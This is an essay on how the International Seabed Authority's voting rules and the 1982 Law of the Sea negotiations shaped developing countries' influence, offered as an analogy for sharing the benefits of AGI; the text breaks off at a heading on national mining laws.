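# Developing countries' voting power in the International Seabed Authority before and after 1994, and what it suggests for sharing the benefits of AGI

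## The deep seabed, the common heritage of mankind and the Authority

The International Seabed Authority (the Authority) is an intergovernmental organisation in Kingston, Jamaica, through which states control mining on the part of the ocean floor that belongs to none of them. Its founding treaty, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, calls this part the Area and defines it as the seabed and subsoil beyond the limits of any state's jurisdiction. Part XI of the Convention governs the Area, makes its minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and gives every member of the Authority one vote in a plenary Assembly, where developing countries hold most of the votes. The main industrial states did not join. In 1994 the Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI (the 1994 Agreement) let small groups of states block decisions of the Authority's executive Council.

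The episode is relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Most states lack the chips, capital or staff to build it. Developing countries were in a similar position over the seabed in the 1970s. They wanted a share of the proceeds from a technology that others owned, and they had to find out how much influence their votes gave them when the owners could refuse to join.

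### Nodules

Polymetallic nodules are roughly potato-shaped lumps of rock that lie on the deep ocean floor or half-buried in it. They contain manganese, nickel, copper, cobalt and other metals. The expedition of the British research ship HMS Challenger found them in 1873. They lie mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific, between Hawaii and Mexico, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a report on the Authority's July meetings. Explorers have since found two other kinds of deposit in the Area: cobalt-rich crusts on underwater mountains and metal sulphides around hydrothermal vents.

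The nodules were a curiosity for almost a century. Estimates by John L. Mero, whose book *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* appeared in 1965, changed that. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, read the estimates to the General Assembly's First Committee on the morning of 1 November 1967 (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). The figures below are for the Pacific alone, and the years of supply assume the 1960 rate of world consumption that Pardo gave.

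| Metal | Amount in Pacific nodules (billion tons) | Years of supply in nodules | Years of supply in known land reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 | 200,000 | 40 |

These numbers were less certain than they sounded. Pardo gave two estimates for the total weight of nodules in the Pacific, 90 billion tons and 1.7 trillion tons. Mero's figure for manganese alone exceeds the lower estimate, so the table can be right only if the total is near the higher one.

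Mero also thought that mining would be profitable. He put the cost of raising, shipping and processing a ton of nodules at about $28.50, and the value of the metal in it at $40 to $100. Pardo told the committee that commercial exploitation was imminent and that a prototype submersible for the purpose was already under construction. But the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, a briefing for US legislators, notes that deep-seabed mining there has yet to occur, and in July 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin still described it as an activity that nobody had ever undertaken. The forecasts mattered because governments negotiated the Authority's powers in the belief that a great deal of money would soon depend on them.

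Cheap metal from the sea also threatened countries that depended on exporting the same minerals. Mero calculated that an operation large enough to meet all US demand for nickel would also produce three times the manganese and twice the cobalt that the United States used in a year. Pardo warned that unrestricted mining would hold down prices and shrink the exporting countries' markets. These countries later got seats of their own on the Council.

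### Pardo's proposal and resolution 2749

Malta had asked for a place on the General Assembly's agenda in August 1967. Pardo's argument began with a gap in the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, which gave a coastal state sovereign rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, as far down as anyone could exploit it. National claims could therefore extend into deeper water as technology improved. The jurist Shigeru Oda argued that, on this wording, all seabed counted as continental shelf, so coastal states could extend their claims until they met in mid-ocean. Pardo said governments were already moving in that direction, and cited US leases of seabed under several hundred fathoms of water.

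Pardo called it an illusion for a developing country with a long ocean coast to hope to benefit from such a division. He did not believe that a technologically advanced state would leave rich deposits alone merely because they lay under the nominal jurisdiction of a state unable to mine them. He told the committee that "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer," and he expected an arms race on the ocean floor and a scramble larger than the colonial one for Africa and Asia.

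Pardo also read out the opposing view of a member of the US House of Representatives, who saw no reason to hurry. The congressman thought existing law was reasonable and feared that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone had the means to mine. Pardo replied that governments should look at the question before events took an irreversible course. Opposing blocs of states took up these positions again in the 1970s and 1980s.

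The phrase "common heritage" was already in use. Pardo quoted a July 1967 resolution in which a world conference of lawyers and judges had applied it to the high seas. Odunton (2012), then the Authority's Secretary-General, recalled that Pardo's own proposal combined the principle with a "special agency" for the international seabed. The practical meaning of the principle remained unsettled for some time. *The Common Heritage* (Pardo, 1975) collects his speeches from these years, and one from November 1968 still has a part headed "What is the Common Heritage?"

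In *Resolution 2340 (XXII)* of December 1967, the UN General Assembly first referred the subject to an ad hoc committee and asked for an account of its scientific, technical, economic and legal aspects. On 17 December 1970, it adopted resolution 2749 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. There it declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and called for exploration and exploitation to benefit mankind as a whole, regardless of where states were located. The negotiators of the Convention later took the resolution as their starting point and named it in the preamble (United Nations, 2015).

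The vote was lopsided partly because it committed governments to little. A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, and governments could agree that the seabed belonged to everyone while disagreeing about who should run it.

### What the Convention requires

Four articles of Part XI set out the common heritage principle, and the 1994 Agreement did not change their wording. The text is in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*.

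Article 136 is one sentence long: the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind.

Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, no state, company or person may appropriate any of it, and nobody may recognise such claims. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority acts, so nobody can sell the nodules while they lie on the seabed. Once a contractor has raised them, they count in law as "minerals", and the contractor may sell them under Part XI and the Authority's rules. Common heritage therefore allows private profit, on terms that the Authority sets.

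Article 140 requires activities in the Area to benefit mankind as a whole, regardless of whether states are coastal or landlocked, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who have not attained full independence. It also requires the Authority to provide for the "equitable sharing" of financial and other economic benefits, without discrimination. Article 141 opens the Area to all states for peaceful purposes only.

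None of the four articles contains a formula for sharing benefits. Article 140 does not specify what a developing country will receive, or when, because the states in the Authority have to decide what counts as equitable. They were still at an early stage in 2026. In its annual report, the International Seabed Authority (2026) mentions a concept note for a Common Heritage Fund as one possible way to distribute revenue. The value of the promise therefore depends heavily on which organ writes the rules and who sits in it.

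### The organs of the Authority

Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority and has one vote in the Assembly. The 1982 text (United Nations, *Part XI. The Area*) makes the Assembly the supreme organ. The Assembly sets general policy, approves the budget, and elects the Council and, from candidates the Council proposes, the Secretary-General.

The Assembly gives final approval to both mining regulations and benefit-sharing rules, but the Council acts first. The Council adopts mining regulations and applies them provisionally until the Assembly approves them. On benefit-sharing, the Assembly votes on the Council's recommendation and, if it does not approve, must return it for reconsideration. A majority in the Assembly can therefore reject a sharing scheme but cannot enact one without the Council's recommendation.

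By its own count, the International Seabed Authority had 172 members at 31 March 2026, made up of 171 states and the European Union. The most recent to join were Kyrgyzstan in September 2025 and Cambodia in February 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count is too high because it adds the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine to a total of 172 that already includes them. In July 2026, 85 states sent representatives to the Assembly, about half the membership.

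The Council is the executive organ. Its 36 members serve four-year terms, and they approve applications to explore or mine, supervise contractors and negotiate the regulations. The Assembly elects them from five groups:

- Group A: four major consumers or importers of the metals that the Area contains.
- Group B: four of the states with the largest investments in seabed mining, made directly or through their nationals.
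- Group C: four major exporters of the same metals from mines on land, at least two of them developing states.
- Group D: six developing states that represent special interests, such as those of landlocked, very populous or least developed countries.
- Group E: eighteen states that give the Council as a whole a fair geographical balance.

Developing states are thus sure of eight seats under groups C and D, and win others mostly through group E. How much influence these seats give them depends on the Council's voting rules, which the 1994 Agreement rewrote.

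The Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts whom governments nominate and the Council elects, does much of the detailed work. The 1982 text gave it 15 members, and by July 2026 it had 41. A company that wants to explore a site must first find a sponsoring state, a party to the Convention that vouches for the company and is responsible for supervising it. The company then submits a plan of work. The Commission reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, and the Council decides whether to approve it. An approved plan becomes a contract with the Authority. The Commission also drafts regulations and assesses the environmental effects of mining.

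The Convention provides for a second expert body, the Economic Planning Commission, to advise on the harm that seabed mining might do to developing countries that export the same metals. In 2025 and 2026, the Council was still working out how to bring it into operation. The Assembly elects a Finance Committee, which advises on the budget and other financial matters.

The Secretariat is small, with 57 established posts in March 2026. Leticia Carvalho of Brazil has headed it as Secretary-General since January 2025. The Authority also has the Enterprise, a mining company that it was to own and run for all states. Disputes over activities in the Area go to a court outside the Authority, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

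### Timeline

- 1 November 1967: Pardo puts the case for international control of the seabed to the General Assembly's First Committee.
- 17 December 1970: the General Assembly adopts resolution 2749.
- 1973 to 1982: the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea negotiates the Convention. The official record, United Nations (1982), gives its conclusion as 10 December 1982, at Montego Bay, Jamaica.
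- 1994: the General Assembly adopts the 1994 Agreement on 28 July. The Convention enters into force on 16 November, and the Authority comes into being the same day.
- 28 July 1996: the 1994 Agreement enters into force.
- Late 2026: the Authority has 172 members, of which 155 had joined the 1994 Agreement by 31 March. On that date 31 exploration contracts were in force, 19 of them for nodules, 8 for sulphides and 4 for crusts. The Authority has authorised no commercial mining, and its July session ended without final rules for it, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while a US company was waiting for permits to mine the Area under American law, without the Authority's consent.

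## The case for majority control by developing countries

Developing countries won their majority in the Assembly by negotiating as a bloc. The Group of 77 takes its name from the 77 states that formed it at a UN trade conference in 1964. By 1979 it had more than 119 members, according to *Letter dated 23 August 1979 from the Chairman* (Carias, 1979), which the head of the Honduran delegation wrote on the Group's behalf. The United Nations then had about 150 members.

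The Group argued that the seabed belongs to everyone, so everyone should have a say in what happens to it, not only the states with the equipment to mine it. In its view, a state without that equipment could protect its share only by voting, and policy should therefore be set by an assembly in which every state has one vote.

### From ownership to votes

The Group of 77 put the claim of ownership into legal form in August 1974, at the conference's session in Caracas. Its *Texto sobre las condiciones de explotación y exploración* (1974) proposed that the Authority hold title to the Area and its resources on behalf of all mankind. The Authority would decide which parts of the seabed to open and choose among applicants by competition, aiming for the widest participation of developing countries. Nobody could appeal its choice. It would keep direct and effective control at all times, whatever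 contracts it signed with mining companies.

Industrial states could appeal to the traditional freedom of the high seas. A fish there belongs to whoever catches it, and some governments thought the same was true of nodules. In the statement that Carias sent, the Group's lawyers replied that neither the 1958 Convention on the High Seas nor customary law dealt with seabed mining, so the traditional freedoms did not extend to it. They also made the bold claim that the common heritage principles, which rested on a General Assembly declaration, were imperative rules that no national law or treaty among a few states could override.

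The Soviet Union accepted the common heritage principle, but its delegate told the conference's seabed committee that the principle gave every country a right to mine, according to the United Nations' *Summary records of meetings of the First Committee 8th meeting* (1974). The delegate said the new organisation should license states, limit the number of licences each could hold, and reserve sections of the richer areas for countries that could not mine yet. This treated "belonging to all" as meaning that anyone may take some, whereas the Group needed it to mean that nobody may take any without the consent of the rest.

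The Group's members argued for majority control partly from experience. Iraq's delegate told the same meeting that oil companies had done his country great harm, and that monopolies must not gain control of the Authority. The delegate of China, which sided with the Group, said that if the superpowers or monopolies controlled mining, the heritage would remain common in name only. An industrial state can work a deposit itself and gain leverage by threatening to go ahead alone, while a government with no engineers, ships or capital can do neither. If those able to act may do so first and settle what they owe later, everyone else depends on their goodwill.

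Most of the speakers that day therefore wanted the Assembly to be the highest body. Tunisia proposed that the Assembly take the most important decisions and that an executive council of similar composition answer to it. China warned that the superpowers could easily manipulate a council with large powers, and opposed a "disguised veto system on the pretext of consensus". Some support came from outside the developing world. Greece said that decisions should be made by majority, with no veto and no weighted votes, because the seabed was common heritage and states were equal. Finland also wanted equal votes.

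Algeria's delegate answered the objection that the Authority would have no means to mine. He said the developed countries had the means and should lend them until the Authority could afford its own. Spain also backed a strong Authority, but its delegate acknowledged that it would be viable only if the richer countries took a political decision to supply the capital and technology. This was the weak point of the case, because a majority could refuse permission to mine but its votes alone could not give the Authority the means to do so.

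Elisabeth Mann Borgese, of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California, described the seabed as common heritage for all peoples to manage for the benefit of all, especially the poorer nations. Few governments objected to sharing the benefits, but they disagreed about sharing the management. *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* (Egede and Charles, 2021) points out that Pardo himself had been cautious about management. He proposed a special agency as trustee because he thought that technologically advanced states would not accept the General Assembly in that role, since small states have the same vote there as large ones. The Group asked for roughly that voting rule.

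### The New International Economic Order

The Group made similar demands about the rest of the world economy. In May 1974, a few weeks before the Caracas session, the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Former colonies had won sovereignty, but many still depended on exporting raw materials at prices they did not control, under trade and financial rules they had not written. A later United Nations study of the legal principles behind the new order covered preferential treatment for developing countries, stable export earnings, permanent sovereignty over natural resources, the right to benefit from science and technology, development assistance and the common heritage of mankind. The preamble of the 1982 Convention reflects this campaign in its expectation that the treaty will contribute to a "just and equitable international economic order".

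Mohammed Bedjaoui (1979), then Algeria's ambassador to the United Nations, argued in *Pour un nouvel ordre économique international* that each age gets the international law that suits its dominant powers. In his account, the ocean voyages of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries produced a law of appropriation, and the industrial revolution produced a colonial law of confiscation. He wanted decolonisation to lead to a law of participation, under which all states would help to make and apply the rules. He compared the poor nations to the plebeians of Rome, who forced the patricians to grant them the Twelve Tables. On this view, an equal vote has value apart from any money it brings in, because people who have no part in making a law have no reason to expect it to serve them.

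Bedjaoui also thought that poor countries had found strength in their unity and in the industrial states' dependence on their raw materials and energy. But no developing country could withhold nodules that lay in mid-ocean, and mining them would make the industrial states less dependent on mines in Africa and Latin America. Controlling the Authority was therefore also a way for exporters to defend what bargaining power they had.

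In *The common heritage of mankind*, van Zyl (1993) accepted that the principle might be among the most equitable in international law, but argued that it came about because states wanted a share of the sea's resources. This does little to weaken the Group's case, which never depended on altruism. The Group assumed that every state would pursue its own interests, and it asked for rules that would allow poor states to do so.

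### The 1969 moratorium

Developing countries had used their majority before the conference began. In resolution 2574 D, the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that, until an international regime existed, states and persons were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that no claim to any part of it would be recognised.

The General Assembly's First Committee approved the draft on 2 December by 52 votes to 27, with 35 abstentions. Sweden and Finland voted in favour. The United States, Liberia and Pardo's own Malta voted against, as did the Soviet Union and its allies. Most of the abstentions came from developing countries. Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969), a Los Angeles law firm that circulated the UN press release to other American lawyers, remarked on the polarisation between developed and undeveloped countries, but the vote did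 not divide cleanly along that line.

The opponents' main objection was that nobody had settled where national jurisdiction ended, so a ban on mining beyond it gave governments a reason to extend their claims. The US representative, Christopher Phillips, predicted "a race to grab and hold the seabed". Norway, Canada and France made similar points. Malta complained that the draft penalised states that had not yet made claims. Chile, Ecuador and Peru, which had been claiming 200 nautical miles of sea since the early 1950s, could vote for the moratorium without giving anything up. Phillips also argued that it made no sense to hold back technology when there would be no minerals to share without it.

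He said the United States would treat the matter as an important question under the UN Charter, which needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The committee's result would have fallen just short of that. The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) gives the final vote on 15 December as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, which was two more votes in favour than a two-thirds majority requires.

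The resolution declared that states were bound, but it had no binding legal effect, as Phillips also noted. Iraq had abstained in the committee, but in 1974 it called on others to respect the resolution. Five years later the Group protested at reports that industrial states planned to pass their own mining laws. The majority could not make the minority follow the rules it announced. Under a treaty, by contrast, states that joined would have to accept what its organs decided.

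### The nickel ceiling

Two provisions of the 1982 text carried the majority's argument into detail. One limited how much metal the seabed could supply.

Algeria's delegate warned at Caracas that some developing countries could lose up to half their export earnings to seabed mining. He wanted a stabilisation fund and automatic compensation, with a formal guarantee, because in his experience promises made at UN trade conferences were not carried out. The Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on the International Zone Extending beyond National Jurisdiction* (1976) asked the Authority to plan output to avoid "at all costs" competition with developing-country exporters, particularly African ones. According to a committee record now in CIA files, another delegate said that the Authority should promote mining only when its own mining policy required it.

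Article 151 of the United Nations text turned this into a formula. For an interim period of up to 25 years, a contractor would need a production authorisation as well as an approved plan of work, and the Authority could not authorise more nickel in total than a ceiling allowed. Let N be world nickel consumption, read off a trend line through the latest 15 years of data. The ceiling for a given year was:

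ceiling = [N(p) − N(s)] + 0.6 × [N(t) − N(p)]

Here, s is the year before the interim period began, p is the year before the first commercial production, and t is the year in which the contractor wanted to produce. The interim period began five years before production, so seabed miners could supply five years' growth in demand plus 60 per cent of growth after that.

Suppose consumption starts at 100 and grows by 4 per cent a year, reaching about 122 just before seabed mining begins and 180 ten years later. The ceiling on seabed production is then the 22 of growth before mining plus 60 per cent of the 58 after it, or about 57, a little under a third of the market. That leaves 123 for mines on land, more than they sold at the start. The formula did not fully protect them, because it let seabed miners supply an amount equal to the growth of the five years before mining, which land mines would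 already have been supplying. If demand grew slowly, a special rule calculated the ceiling from a 3 per cent trend, and seabed miners could then take all the growth.

The Authority had to reserve 38,000 tonnes a year of the total for the Enterprise. No single plan of work could exceed 46,500 tonnes.

The formula counted only nickel. Contractors could sell whatever copper, cobalt and manganese came up with their authorised amount of nickel, and nodules do not contain metals in the proportions that the world buys. On the figures Pardo read out in 1967, a seabed industry that met 30 per cent of world demand for nickel would also meet 40 per cent for cobalt and 80 per cent for manganese, but only about 1 per cent for copper. Chile, a copper exporter, was in little danger with or without a ceiling. Zambia sold mostly copper but also some cobalt. Zaire, the leading cobalt producer, could have lost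 much of its market even if every contractor stayed within the limit.

This made compensation more important than the ceiling to some exporters. Article 151 also required the Assembly, on the Council's recommendation, to set up compensation or other help for developing countries whose earnings suffered seriously. In August 1981 delegates asked the Secretary-General for a preliminary study of the likely damage and, according to United Nations records, left a full study for later. In 1982 the Group proposed an amendment providing for payments into a compensation fund.

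Support for the production ceiling extended beyond poor countries. Canada was a major nickel producer, and Lawrence Herman's *The Niceties of Nickel-Canada and the Production Ceiling Issue*, written during the conference, treats the ceiling as a Canadian concern. The 1994 Agreement removed the ceiling. Egede and Charles, citing the Indian jurist R. P. Anand, judge that the Agreement's changes together weakened the common heritage principle.

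### The review conference

The other provision gave the majority a way to rewrite the mining system. Tunisia had told the Caracas session that the Authority should be able to progress from working with others to mining on its own, and even to a monopoly. The 1982 text let companies and states mine alongside the Enterprise, but article 155 allowed the parties to reopen the arrangement:

1. Fifteen years after 1 January of the year in which commercial production first began, the Assembly would convene a review conference. It would ask, among other things, whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole, prevented monopoly and shared benefits equitably.
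2. The conference would try to agree on any amendments by consensus, and would not vote until it had exhausted the attempt.
3. If it had not agreed on the system of exploration and exploitation within five years of starting, it would have another twelve months in which three quarters of the states parties could adopt amendments.
4. The amendments would go to the parties for ratification. Twelve months after three quarters had ratified, they would enter into force for every party, including those that had voted against them.

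The conference could not abandon the common heritage principle or the ban on national claims, and its amendments could not affect rights under existing contracts. New rules also could not have taken effect until at least 21 years after the first commercial production. Nobody had started commercial production by late 2026, so that period would still not have started.

The threshold was nevertheless within the Group's reach. Its 119 states made up nearly four fifths of the UN's members in 1979, so if everyone joined the Convention and the Group held together, it could supply three quarters of the parties without any industrial state. A government deciding in 1982 whether to ratify therefore had to consider that, a generation later, it might face amendments it could not block. Under the ordinary rules, by contrast, the Council could adopt amendments to Part XI only by consensus. The 1994 Agreement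 also disapplied the three-quarters procedure.

### Equal votes and unequal populations

The Group argues that each state should have a vote because the resources belong to mankind, but ownership by mankind is not the same as ownership by states. Article 157 bases the Authority on the sovereign equality of its members, and Niue, with fewer than 2,000 people, has the same vote in the Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If every person owns an equal part of the seabed, votes should follow population, or at least take some account of it.

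Industrial states could make little use of this objection, because counting by population would also have given developing countries a majority. Paul Engo of Cameroon reminded the conference, in the United Nations' *26a. sesión* (1974), that most of the world's people lived in the third world. India would have held far more of that majority, and small states far less. The Convention made a small allowance for size in group D of the Council, where populous states have a claim to a seat. One state, one vote was also familiar from the General Assembly, and it spared the negotiators an argument over whose formula to use.

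Ownership also does not settle how to manage a thing, which is the harder difficulty. Egede and Charles note that lawyers still disagree over whether common heritage means common ownership or common management. The beneficiaries of a trust own the benefit without running the trust, and Pardo's agency would have worked the same way. Nor does a government's vote guarantee that its citizens will receive the money. Ownership alone therefore does not establish a right to equal votes. The Group's better argument was that states without technology had no other protection, which would apply even if nobody had ever called the seabed a heritage.

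### Exporters, landlocked states and would-be miners

That argument supports a bloc vote only if the members want the same thing, but they disagreed about production. Zaire and Zambia, which mined the same metals on land, wanted seabed mining to be limited and late. A country with no such mines stood to gain from cheap metal and from the Authority's revenue, both of which required a lot of mining. Article 150 did not resolve the disagreement. It called for developing the Area's resources and increasing the supply of minerals, but also for protecting developing exporters from the consequences. The Authority would earn nothing on any nickel that the production ceiling kept on the seabed.

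Landlocked states, fourteen of them in Africa, had a different complaint, about the 200-nautical-mile national zones that many coastal members of the Group wanted. Bhutan's delegate told the 1974 meeting that these zones would put most of the minerals that could be reached soon under national control, which would negate the idea of a common heritage. Afghanistan, Bolivia, Mali, Nepal and Zambia also worked with two landlocked states in the Soviet bloc, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, to draft articles on access to the sea. Bolivia and Zambia were both landlocked and mineral exporters, so interests were divided within some governments as well as between them.

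Some members also hoped to mine. In 1982 the conference named India a pioneer investor, with early rights to a site, alongside France, Japan and the Soviet Union. India had reasons that Zambia did not share for wanting secure contracts.

One supporter of the Group, the delegate who wanted mining to wait for the Authority's policy, argued that nearly all developing countries were potential mineral producers, so protecting today's exporters would one day protect the rest. Sudan's delegate told the United Nations conference in 1982 that his country had always sympathised with the land-based producers. The Group also gave each faction something: exporters got a ceiling and a compensation clause, landlocked states got special consideration and a claim to Council seats, and everyone got a promise of revenue.

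The treaty package included each faction's demands, which kept more than a hundred governments together for most of a decade. Their unity is good evidence that they shared an interest in having the votes, whatever they meant to do with them. But the demands also made the package expensive, and rich maritime states would have to pay for most of it.

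## The case for a veto for the states that invest

The United States stood to pay more towards this package than any other country. In 1981 its new president, Ronald Reagan, suspended serious negotiation for a year while officials reviewed the draft. On 29 January 1982 he announced that American delegates would return with six conditions. The treaty must not deter mining. It must assure qualified miners of access, give states a say that reflected their interests and financial contributions, and leave each state free to refuse amendments. It must also avoid bad precedents for other organisations and be likely to pass the Senate, so it should contain no compulsory transfer of private technology and no funding for national liberation movements. Reagan said his administration would support ratification if the conference met these conditions (Reagan Library, 1982).

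The industrial states' case for a veto is that they and their mining companies bear the financial risk. A seabed miner spends for years on surveys, ships and processing plants before selling any metal, and cannot move the deposit elsewhere if the rules change. Its government also pays a large share of the Authority's costs. A majority of states that have spent little on either the mining or the Authority can raise fees, limit production or refuse a permit and lose little themselves. The industrial states therefore wanted the rules fixed before anyone invested, and the power to block changes afterwards.

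### Reagan's objections

On 9 July 1982, ten weeks after the conference adopted the Convention, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. His statement (Reagan Library, 1982) lists five problems, all in the part on seabed mining. Bernard Oxman, a law professor who had served in the US delegation, later matched the American complaints to the Convention articles that prompted them in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994). The table splits one of Reagan's five points, which covered both technology and liberation movements.

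| Objection | Where in the 1982 text | What the text provided |
|---|---|---|
| It would deter mining | Articles 150 and 151; Annex III, article 13 | A production ceiling, a $500,000 application fee and a $1 million annual fee |
| The United States lacked a fair role in decisions | Articles 159 to 161 | One vote per state in the Assembly, and no veto in the Council for any named state or group |
| Amendments could bind it without its approval | Article 155 | After a review conference, three quarters of the parties could change the mining system for all |
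| Companies would have to transfer technology | Annex III, article 5 | A duty to license mining technology to the Enterprise, and in some cases to developing states |
| Liberation movements might receive money | Articles 140 and 160 | Revenue-sharing that could include peoples not yet independent |
| Qualified miners had no assured access | Articles 151 and 162; Annex III, articles 6 and 7 | Separate approvals for the plan of work and for production, with a choice among applicants if the ceiling left too little room |

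Some of these provisions came from the United States. In 1976 the Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, offered to help finance the Enterprise and to provide for technology transfer if companies could mine alongside it. He also accepted a temporary limit on production, tied to growth in the nickel market. Developing countries gave up their demand for a near-monopoly because of that offer, and in 1982 they saw a later Republican administration trying to withdraw what Kissinger had offered in return.

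### Paying for a competitor

Two American negotiators, James Malone and Leigh Ratiner, defended the new policy at a symposium in Berkeley on 20 February 1982. Malone was Reagan's special representative to the conference, and Ratiner was counselor to the delegation's chairman. *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron 1985) contains their remarks and those of their critics.

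To make his case, Ratiner said that the United States consumed about 25 per cent of the world's raw materials and paid about 25 per cent of the United Nations budget. Its taxpayers would also guarantee 25 per cent of the credit of the Enterprise, which would compete with American mining companies. Yet the draft reserved three of the Council's 36 seats for socialist states and none for the United States or its allies.

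Both men also complained of a conflict of interest, because countries that mined the same metals on land would vote on whether a rival source could open. Steelmakers cannot do without manganese, and Ratiner cited forecasts that most manganese ore would come from South Africa and the Soviet Union by the 1990s. He thought it foolhardy to let exporters control American access to an alternative, though he did not blame them for protecting themselves.

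Alvaro de Soto of Peru, replying for the Group of 77, said he had spent several years trying to set up a copper cartel and found it impossible. He thought cartels in nickel, manganese and cobalt were no more promising. Canada's ambassador, Alan Beesley, added that his country's major mines were running at 60 per cent of capacity because the world was producing too much metal. Their evidence weakened the fear of a shortage but did not remove the conflict of interest.

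Paul Engo of Cameroon, who had chaired the seabed negotiations, objected that the same reasoning applied to the investors. A veto would let them judge their own case, and he thought they would obviously be tempted to abuse it. He contrasted an "unproven tyranny of the majority" with the proven tyranny of the minority that he saw in the UN Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. He also argued that members would finance the Authority only until it could support itself, so their temporary funding could not justify a permanent veto. He asked what political and economic interests the United States had beyond those of other nations.

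Engo's point about money is a good one, but the investors can still make a narrower claim, that nobody should be able to shut down a competitor by vote. This claim would hold even if the United States paid nothing. It supports a power to block decisions, which is less than the Americans first requested.

Malone told a US House committee on 23 February that a nation should have "affirmative influence" over the issues most important to it, and the means to prevent harmful decisions. His testimony appears in *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?*, a set of teaching materials from the University of Hawaii. De Soto took the demand to mean that the United States wanted to impose any rule it liked and block any it disliked. In April the delegation dropped its demand that the United States and a few allies be able to push through the Authority's rules. Oxman later argued that the two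 kinds of influence are hard to separate, because a state that can block a decision can bargain over its replacement.

### Predictable approval

Malone wanted approval to depend only on whether an applicant met objective standards. He thought the Authority should have to accept a government's certificate that its company was qualified, unless technical experts agreed unanimously that the certificate was false or improper. A bank can judge in advance whether an applicant would pass such a test, but it cannot easily predict a vote among 36 governments that can trade their votes for concessions on other issues.

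Engo replied that the draft already gave most of this protection. Once the Legal and Technical Commission had recommended a plan of work, the Council could reject it only by consensus, so one friendly government could save the application. But if the Commission recommended against a plan or made no recommendation, approval needed three quarters of the Council. Even a successful applicant still needed a production authorisation under the nickel ceiling. Malone was therefore right that an applicant could meet every standard and still be unable to mine.

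The Americans' fear that the Authority would send mining revenue to liberation movements such as the Palestine Liberation Organization was also partly exaggerated. Under the 1982 text, the Council could recommend a distribution of revenue only by consensus, so any member could have blocked it. Even so, Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman who favoured a treaty, told the Berkeley meeting that the revenue provision alone could kill it in the Senate, and that compulsory technology transfer could too. Malone called the compulsory transfer a forced sale of one of America's greatest assets. Engo answered that it was a licence on fair commercial terms, available only when the Enterprise could not buy what it needed on the open market.

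### Amendments without the Senate

The objection to amendments had the firmest constitutional basis. Under the US Constitution, the president may ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The review conference's amendments would have bound the United States even if the Senate had not consented to them. Ratiner thought this provision alone was enough to prevent American ratification.

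A state that disliked an amendment could leave the Convention. Malone did not consider this a remedy, because a country whose companies had already invested in a mine under the treaty would lose the legal basis for their investment by leaving.

Engo denied that there was a constitutional problem, because legislatures would have twelve months to consider an amendment before it took effect. But extra time does not help a legislature that wants to refuse. His better argument was that if every change needed consensus, states that liked the existing system could block change indefinitely, leaving everyone else with bad terms even if the review found that the system had failed. Majority amendment would prevent this, but the investor would then carry the risk of new terms.

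### The vote of 30 April 1982

The final session opened in New York on 8 March. According to a draft of the State Department's *Report of the United States Delegation* (1982), little bargaining took place there. The Americans circulated a book of amendments, known from its cover as the Green Book, but the Group of 77 declined to negotiate on it. Eleven mostly smaller Western states, among them Canada, Australia and Sweden, proposed a compromise. The Group would discuss it only if the changes went no further than those it proposed, while the Americans said it did not address production limits, Council voting or liberation movements.

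In the last week the conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, made some changes himself. He guaranteed the largest consumer of the minerals a Council seat, which was meant for the United States, and raised the majority needed for review-conference amendments from two thirds to three quarters. The US delegation concluded that the text still met none of Reagan's objectives and demanded a recorded vote.

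| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| For | 130 | Most developing countries, with France, Japan, Canada and others |
| Against | 4 | United States, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela |
| Abstained | 17 | West Germany, United Kingdom, Belgium, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Thailand, and the Soviet bloc except Romania |

Reagan said in July that the states voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product and paid more than 60 per cent of contributions to the United Nations. That total combines governments that disagreed with one another. The Soviet Union abstained because it thought the conference had favoured American companies in a resolution protecting "pioneer investors", the companies and states that had already spent money on exploration. The Soviet Union had to sign the Convention to qualify, whereas an American company in an international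 consortium could qualify through a partner's government even if the United States did not sign. The UN's legal counsel agreed with the Soviet reading, but Koh left the text unchanged.

The investing states were also divided. France, India and Japan, all pioneer investors, voted for the Convention. They were willing to put money into mining, or at least to keep that option open, under rules that the United States called unworkable.

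### National mining laws

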